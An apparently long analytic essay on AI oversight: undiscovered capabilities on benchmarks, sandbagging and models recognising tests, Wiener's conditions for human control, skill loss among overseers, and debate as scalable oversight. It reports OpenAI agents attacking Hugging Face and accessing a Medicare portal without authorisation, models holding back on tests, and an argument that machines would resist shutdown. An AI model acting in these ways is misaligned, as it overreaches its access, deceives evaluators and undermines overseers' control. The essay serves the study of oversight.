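This reply depends on which ability is relevant. A system may be better than its overseer at producing work without being better at judging it, as when Hume compared cycle counts. Uneven abilities can also help the overseer. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, authors who had each spent months on the question recognised poor research from agents that could run experiments far faster than they could. But a company that gives its agents thousands of questions will not have someone who has spent that long on each one.

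## Capability overhang and abilities no one has found yet

A test records what a model did in one setup, and the model may have been capable of more. "Capability overhang" is the usual term for ability or potential that exists but that nobody has found or put to use. Writers on AI use the term in at least three senses.

### Three uses of the term

The oldest use of "overhang" concerns computing power. Bostrom and some earlier writers imagined a world where fast computers were plentiful but nobody yet knew how to program them to think as well as people. Once somebody wrote the program, it could immediately run at great speed or in huge numbers of copies.

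Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, used the term "capability overhang" in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, for abilities that a released model has without its makers knowing. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew all the ways it could be misused either. He expected the cleverest uses to emerge over months and years through "a process of collective discovery".

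OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. As evidence, it reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. OpenAI sells that computing power, so it has an interest in convincing customers that they should close the gap.

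Undiscovered abilities matter most for oversight, because nobody can design a check for an ability they do not know exists. Overseers can still prepare for an ability that people know about but seldom use. Unused computing power affects how quickly AI might improve, but people can measure it by counting chips.

### Why a score is a lower bound

For a given model, task and budget of money, time and tools, one can define

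undiscovered ability = best attainable performance − best performance shown so far

Capability overhang, the gap between the best performance a model could reach and the best it has shown, can't be negative, because a model can do anything it has already done. Nobody can calculate the gap in advance, since the best attainable performance is unknown. When someone gets a better result from the same model, we learn only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

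A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. The two runs together solved 8 different problems, so each run missed two that the model could solve.

A score can overstate a model's ability if the model was lucky, had seen the answers in training or found a way to cheat. The score's reliability as a lower bound therefore depends on how well the result was checked.

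### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which means that 60 per cent is not the share of games won. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these percentages for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

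| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The harnesses differed in what they let the model remember. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the software passes it back. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. The best run with these features also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run in the standard harness.

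OpenAI had described the same effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the standard harness, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every action, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

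Anyone who saw only Astra's standard result would have underestimated the model by at least 37 points. OpenAI would not have, because it had built the memory features and knew how they had helped Sol. The case is therefore good evidence that a tester can miss an ability, but not that Astra's designers missed one.

The gap doesn't measure progress either, because both scores come from the same model. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol was tested in the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that same harness, as TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

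A company can also raise the score of a model it did not build. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the benchmark, then cleared every level in a harness that the chip maker Nvidia wrote. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a model can clear a level inefficiently. A harness made for one benchmark may also contain some of its author's understanding of the games, in which case not all of the gain comes from the model.

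After OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize defended its standard harness on the grounds that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when ranking models, but someone deciding how dangerous a model could be needs the best result a determined user could get with any harness. Astra's better set-up also gave less to examine to ARC Prize, which cannot read the private reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve.

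### Open problems on a fixed budget

The size of the budget matters too. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 for Epoch AI that were still open in August 2026 and hard enough that a solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

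Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the spending limit alone would have excluded them. Luck also mattered, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts.

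Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in a set of *n* such numbers is never below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The conjecture had been open for 95 years when Astra disproved it during the official run. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) leaves this result out of the official score of 3 per cent because it cost $405. Astra could spend that much only because Epoch first charged its work at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol.

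Astra did not solve 63 of the problems, and Epoch had it try 56 of those between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. Astra may still be able to solve some of them. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, it would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). But finding out is expensive, since all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

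The requirement to use Lean may hide more ability. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the 68 problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not show that Astra could have solved 17.

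Some abilities stay hidden because nobody thinks to ask for them. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed. Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample in July 2026 and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. If nobody at Anthropic had tried the problem, the company released the model without knowing that it could settle the conjecture.

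Something similar may have happened after OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that Sol and Fable then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat windows. The claim is second-hand, and a user who knows that a problem has a solution knows it is worth asking about. If the claim is true and the two models didn't look up the published proof, customers had access to this ability before anyone used it.

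### Whether designers could be surpassed without knowing

These cases support an argument that oversight could fall behind without anyone noticing:

1. Designers set safeguards according to a model's measured ability.
2. Measured ability can lag behind actual ability.
3. So a model may surpass its designers before they know it, while its safeguards are those meant for a weaker system.

The conclusion also requires that the undiscovered ability exceed what the designers can do. A model might be twice as good as its test results suggest and still be worse than its designers. Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture meets this requirement, but a higher score on an easy test might not.

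The leading AI companies largely base their safeguards on how a model scores in tests for dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as a common trigger for safety plans. A model that scores below its true ability may therefore be released with too few safeguards. But developers can apply some protections whatever the score, such as cutting off the model's internet access during tests. Underestimating a model does less harm when more of its protections work this way.

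The ARC-AGI-3 and Erdős results show that the premise about measurement holds for puzzles and mathematics. They are weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, because developers may look harder for those before releasing a model.

Defenders of current practice can reply that designers know about the problem and can allow for it. Designers can put more effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a system's best performance. They can also leave a safety margin. Suppose a developer wants extra safeguards for any model that could reach 80 per cent on some test. With a margin of 10 points, it adds them once a model scores 70 per cent. If the test were ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, Astra's score of 62.7 per cent would have been too low to trigger the safeguards with that margin, but high enough with a margin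 of 20 points.

A margin is certain to work only if it is at least as large as the undiscovered ability, and nobody knows how large that is. Developers can estimate it from how much earlier models improved after release, but that improvement varies widely. For example, better memory added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, while no harness could have added more than a few points to a score already near 100. A very large margin would be safe, but it would also restrict many harmless models.

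Elicitation is more promising where designers know what they are looking for. A company that spends billions on training can easily afford a few hundred thousand dollars for repeated attempts at a dangerous task, and it can test the model in the harnesses that customers are likely to build. These steps would have addressed both the ARC-AGI-3 gap and the Erdős budget. They would not help with a question that nobody at the company thinks of, and a released model has far more users than the company has testers. The reply therefore weakens the argument mainly for abilities that designers already know to test for.

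### Recognising tests and holding back

The gaps described so far come from the tester's software, budget or choice of questions. The model can also cause a gap by behaving differently when it recognises a test, or by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each type, the model will rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 89 per cent of the time. Among the closed models, the newest in each family scored highest.

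This measures an ability, not how often models consider the possibility unprompted. Figures for that vary widely. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the rate in its own tests "extremely low". The tests were very different, so there is probably no single rate. These figures are all lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

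Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Still, it reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A few such cases could matter a lot if they involve the most capable models.

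A model that recognizes it is being tested and acts on this might hold back and score lower, or it might exploit the fact that the task is a test and score higher than its ability warrants. In the second case, its score would no longer be a lower bound on its ability.

Most evidence on deliberate underperformance concerns whether models can do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which several closed models underperformed markedly when researchers instructed them to. Taylor and colleagues found that testers could not reliably identify models trained to underperform, although further training restored the models' full performance. In both cases people caused the underperformance, so neither result measures how often a model would underperform unprompted.

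Even a low rate of holding back would weaken the case for safety margins. Developers base these margins on how much earlier models improved with better tools and more attempts. If those models performed at full ability and a new one holds back, their improvements are a poor guide to how far the new model's abilities exceed its test results. Further training is the more hopeful remedy, but Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial models may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that holds back for its own reasons.

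### Whether an overhang makes progress sudden

Unused computing power could make progress sudden if software is the only thing missing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the past few years have partly followed this pattern. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and much of the text needed for training was in digital form. The supply of computing power for AI has since grown a thousandfold, but this took years because companies had to redesign chips, build data centres and raise money.

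Much of that slack is gone. Demand for computing power now exceeds supply, and even four-year-old chips have become more expensive to rent. A new and better program would therefore have few idle machines to run on. Its owner could still move chips from other work, so the shortage makes a sudden jump harder but doesn't rule it out.

Undiscovered abilities can produce a different kind of jump. When somebody finds a better harness, every copy of a model can use it as soon as the software is available, without new training. What people know the model can do may then change overnight, and an overseer who relied on the old score has to catch up as quickly as if the model itself had improved.

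The counter-argument is that using an ability takes time, access and organisation. A business that learns a model can do some job still has to give the model the right data, redesign the work around it and decide who checks the results. Heavy users of AI agents already pay hundreds of dollars a month, and some engineers spend hundreds a day. People have to digest even a machine-checked proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom write that this work on the Erdős solutions has only begun. The gap OpenAI describes between what AI can do and the value people get from it is also evidence that adoption is slow.

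This argument is strong against sudden change across a whole economy but weaker against misuse that needs to succeed only once. The most expensive of Astra's successful attempts on the Erdős problems took 84 hours and cost $1,384, which one person with access to the model could afford. Someone who found a dangerous ability at a similar price would not need an organisation to adopt it. The delay would help overseers only if they used it to find the ability first.

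## What human control requires

Overseers who find a dangerous ability in time must still be able to act on what they know. Wiener's 1960 article explains this requirement by treating human action as feedback, in which people act, see what happens and adjust. He used a comparison with ataxia, a loss of muscle coordination, to show that an off switch is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

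His account implies three conditions. An overseer needs information about what the machine is doing, has to understand it in time to act, and must have the power to intervene. Wiener worried most about time. A driver who sees a wall and brakes may hit it anyway. One can write the time condition as

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and damage that nobody can undo. A car on a motorway travels about 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react, so if the wall is 40 metres away, the quality of the brakes doesn't matter.

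A machine no cleverer than its makers can escape their control by being faster than they are. Wiener granted that people may always be able to understand a machine they have built "sooner or later", but it may have finished its work long before then, when criticism is no longer of use. The sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned if he had needed to look up the spell for stopping the broom in his master's books. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance. The inequality also suggests making *t*(harm) longer, for example by building in a delay before any action that people cannot reverse.

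A fourth condition, the overseer's competence, is less prominent in Wiener's article. Competence is the lasting ability that lets an overseer understand the particular case at hand. Overseers can gradually lose it even while the screens, the schedule and the off switch stay in place.

### Nominal and effective control

Philosophers and lawyers have approached the subject through the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" without agreeing what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, since that person's whole job may be to press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions:

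- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or the facts had been different, its behaviour would have been different too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is conscientious. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then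 has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

The European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, takes a more practical approach. *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and *Article 26* covers the choice of overseers. The table compares both accounts with the four conditions.

| Condition | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | EU AI Act |
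|---|---|---|
| Information | The system responds to the relevant facts | Overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies |
| Understanding in time | Someone understands the system's abilities and likely effects, perhaps only in advance | Overseers can interpret the output correctly |
| Power to intervene | Not necessarily during the operation | Overseers can override the output and stop the system safely |
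| Competence | Someone is able and motivated to do their part | Overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority" |

The philosophical account is less strict than Wiener's about intervention. It allows a commander to have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can recall, provided the weapon does what the commander had good reason to expect. Alignment then takes the place of an off switch. The account is stricter about responsibility, which is not part of Wiener's feedback loop. Neither account guarantees good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it.

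Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar, but sets no limit on how long overseers may take to notice a fault and press it. It also requires that overseers be able to do all these things, which leaves open whether they will. The Act does recognise this problem, as it calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

A person has nominal control over something if they have the formal right to stop it, and effective control if they really would stop it if it went wrong. Surgery helps to show the difference. A patient under anaesthetic has no information and no power to intervene, and probably couldn't tell a good incision from a bad one even if awake. The patient exercises control earlier, by choosing the surgeon and agreeing to a particular operation. After that, safety depends on the surgeon's skill and intentions and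 on the institutions that keep surgeons in check.

An airline passenger may notice that something is wrong and have plenty of time to think about it, but has no access to the controls. Giving passengers an override would make flying more dangerous because they lack the competence to use it. Pilots have both the access and the competence, but they still leave split-second decisions to a collision-avoidance system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot could have checked and didn't, that omission may make the pilot responsible for a later collision.

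A reviewer who approves computer code without reading it is a harder case. The code is on the screen, and the reviewer has time to study it, may be an excellent programmer, and could reject it with one click. All four conditions seem to hold, yet the control is only nominal because it fails the tracking condition. A reviewer who approves everything would have approved a faulty change too, so the approval carries no information about the code. By this test, the unconscious patient has more control than the reviewer, at least over which operation takes place, because the patient would have refused a different one.

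Most real overseers fall between the patient and the pilot. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the idea of meaningful control to scientists who use machine learning, and treats control as a matter of degree. That seems right for code review too, since a reviewer who reads one change in ten has more control than one who reads none.

### Two incidents in 2026

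In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The wider attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and the intrusion into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI did not at first realise that the agents were its own. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch to ask about the effects. On 19 July OpenAI was investigating a breach of its internal systems and began cancelling the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some more, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies had been investigating the same incident.

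OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time, but it didn't learn that they had attacked another company until a week after the attack ended. Outsiders can't easily judge why this took so long. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, but reportedly asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

The other incident took even longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the email on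 11 September and alerted the country's cyber security agency on 15 September.

The email came 84 days after the access. For about eight weeks, nobody responsible for either the agent or the portal seems to have known about the access. The government's systems had missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official inquiry would ask why. OpenAI then knew for almost four more weeks before the people in charge of the portal did. The agent's speed and cleverness played no part in this second delay. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

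Both incidents failed the time condition, but they are evidence about speed, scale and monitoring, and do not by themselves show that the agents were more intelligent than their overseers. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack failed. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. Hugging Face's explanation was that agents let an attacker try more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. In the Medicare case, even a much slower agent would have gone unnoticed while nobody was monitoring it.

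### How overseers lose competence, and gain it

Better monitoring gives overseers more information but doesn't make them better at judging it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, warns that their judgment will get worse. People keep a skill by practising it, and AI systems now do the work that gave them practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may lose the feel for what a contract has left out. On this argument, a better system weakens oversight because people hand more of the work over to it and get less practice.

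The evidence for this is still thin. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, the share in which these doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so other changes, such as in patients or workload, may explain part of the drop.

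*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly more efficient. This is evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, which is different from losing one, though a company that needs competent reviewers in ten years should worry about both.

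Skilled people may also fail to use their skills. The World Economic Forum article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots relied on an automated aid. When the aid missed a problem or gave a wrong prompt, the pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the mistake was available. More flight training might not have helped.

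People can also learn from machines that outperform them. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that machines would learn more than people only if people had "ceased to learn". His example was a checkers program that regularly beat its inventor, Samuel, until Samuel learned a little more about the game. The anecdote is weak evidence, because it is hard to reconcile with Burck's report from the same year that the program consistently beat Samuel.

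Go and chess provide better evidence. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat leading professionals, and players began to make more moves that nobody had tried before. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that human games seemed to lack and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind, but the study was very small and had no comparison group.

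The best programs remain far stronger than any player despite both results. But Go differs from the colonoscopies in that professionals study with programs and then have to play without them, so they keep practising the skill. The World Economic Forum article recommends much the same for office work, with regular periods in which people do the job unaided, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. It goes too far in suggesting that an overseer who can't do the work unaided can only sign it off. Hume, for example, could judge Claude's chip program by its cycle count, though such checks may not exist for other work.

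### Auditing what people understand

People are handing over more work to AI in software than in any other field. Bodkin and colleagues measured how closely people review code in open-source AI projects, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They compared early 2024, before programming agents were common, with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. For changes without detectable AI use, the share that somebody other than the author formally reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent. But by June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of its earlier level for changes without detectable AI use and 36 per cent for changes with it.

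Much of this fall may reflect the volume of code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have dropped to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but giving each line less attention. The lower rate could also mean that the code has improved. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may review their code differently from open-source projects, although Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says that he "barely" looks at raw code any more.

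They propose testing whether staff understand their own work. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick a piece of research or engineering and question the staff responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. Together, they must show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and a good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry could. If they fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it.

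Auditors would give little notice and would ask what people understood when they approved the work, so studying just before meeting the auditors should not help. This applies Wiener's point about timing, because understanding that comes only after approval doesn't count.

Auditors could examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

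1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is 25 per cent, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If *f* is 5 per cent, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Samples of this size are enough to detect a general loss of understanding, but not to find every dangerous case. In a company with 1,000 contributions, 250 of which would fail, 17 random audits would find about four of the 250 on average.

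No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They also discuss the risks that auditors who depend on a company for money or access will go easy on it, and that staff will take the blame for systems they cannot really control. They address the second risk by making understanding a collective duty and forbidding any punishment of individuals. Auditors also need to be as expert as the people they question, and fewer people will be able to do the auditing if programmers in general lose the habit of reading code.

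### Whether intelligence and obedience conflict

Wiener doubted that people could keep control of a sufficiently intelligent machine even with good information and enough time. He compared the problem to slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and also subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

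This could mean that an intelligent being will have wishes of its own and follow them. The usual reply is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, reversing one sign in Samuel's checkers program would have made it equally good at learning to lose its pieces. The Greek philosopher resented slavery because he was a human being with his own life to lead, and no amount of reasoning skill would by itself give a machine that motive.

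The reply shows that an intelligent and obedient machine is possible, but not that current training methods would produce one. It also allows for a brilliant machine with terrible aims. A machine with almost any aim other than obedience would have some reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve that aim once it was off. So the conflict Wiener described may return unless designers succeed in making deference to people one of the machine's aims.

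The master in Wiener's example could lose control even if the philosopher were perfectly loyal. If the master asks for advice, can find nothing wrong with it and follows it every time, he still gives the orders, but the philosopher in effect decides what they are. The independence of ability and aims doesn't prevent this, because the cause is the master's lack of competence rather than any disobedience.

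How much that matters depends on which decisions the master can still judge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between a person's immediate reasons, such as the intention to send a particular draft, and more distant ones. An assistant can follow the immediate reasons and still fail the distant ones, for example by sending every letter as instructed while the correspondence as a whole ruins a friendship. Wiener thought of chess in similar layers, with tactics at the bottom, strategy above them, and the general considerations behind the strategy above that. He expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. People could then leave the tactics to a machine and choose the strategy themselves, as long as they could still tell when the tactics no longer served it.

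## Whether a weaker judge can check stronger work

Leaving the tactics to a machine is safe only if people can still judge what it does. A common argument says that they lose this ability once the machine surpasses them:

1. Overseeing a system requires judging its work.
2. Judging work requires the ability to produce it.
3. Designers whom a system has surpassed lack that ability.
4. So they cannot oversee the system.

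Most of the disagreement concerns the second premise.

### Finding an answer and checking it

A judge does not always need to be able to do the work it checks. Someone looking for the factors of 8051 could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in school takes about 90,000 small multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes from the product. If a machine found a way, a person who can only multiply could still check its answers.

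Computer scientists describe this difference with classes of questions. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP includes the questions of whether 8051 has a factor below 90, where the factor is the proof, and whether a school can fit its lessons into a timetable without clashes, where the timetable is the proof. Nobody has proved that any question in NP lies outside P, so finding an answer might never be much harder than checking one, but most computer scientists doubt it.

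*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the complexity classes P and NP to ways of training AI. Training a system to copy demonstrations resembles P, because people have to do the task themselves. Training it on ratings resembles NP, because people only have to judge the result. For example, a person who cannot steer a robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one.

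NP covers only some of what an overseer needs to check, because it guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A timetable without clashes proves that one exists, but if none exists, there may be no proof much shorter than going through the possibilities. An overseer who asks whether a plan is the best available faces the same problem, because a "yes" would mean that no better plan exists.

### Questioning a stronger prover

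A judge can sometimes ask questions to test a claim that has no short written proof. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If she is right every time, the man has very good evidence of a difference he cannot see.

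In an interactive proof, a verifier of limited ability questions a prover of unlimited ability that may be lying. By 1992 computer scientists had proved that a polynomial-time verifier can settle any question in PSPACE this way. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Examining every continuation could take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer only has to store the one it is examining.

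The theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when some steps depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. The verifier can ask people for these judgements, but there is no formula for them that a protocol could manipulate. The paper shows that a verifier can still check such work efficiently if two provers compete.

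### Debate between two systems

Irving and colleagues had proposed such a competition in 2018. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Go shows how a second system can help a weaker judge. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of about the same strength can judge it directly. But another copy of AlphaZero can reply with the best countermove, and the two can play to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score.

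In the theory, an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. With one statement from each side, Alice can win on a question *q* if she has some statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies:

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each round adds another quantifier, either "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that perfect play settles any question in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

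Counting primes is one example of how a weaker judge could check stronger work. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to split her total into a figure for the numbers below 500,000 and a figure for the rest, and at least one of them will be wrong. Bob picks a figure he says is wrong, and Alice splits that one in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime and awards the win, having done only some addition and one test instead of counting all the primes.

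This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, because Bob may miss the lies of a much stronger Alice. They must not collude or be able to fake the evidence they show the judge. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". They worry that people will side with whoever tells them what they already believe, and that good arguments may rely on concepts the judge does not have. A judge can sometimes check that a conclusion follows without knowing what its terms mean, but it is unclear how often this works outside mathematics.

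### Flaws that neither side can find

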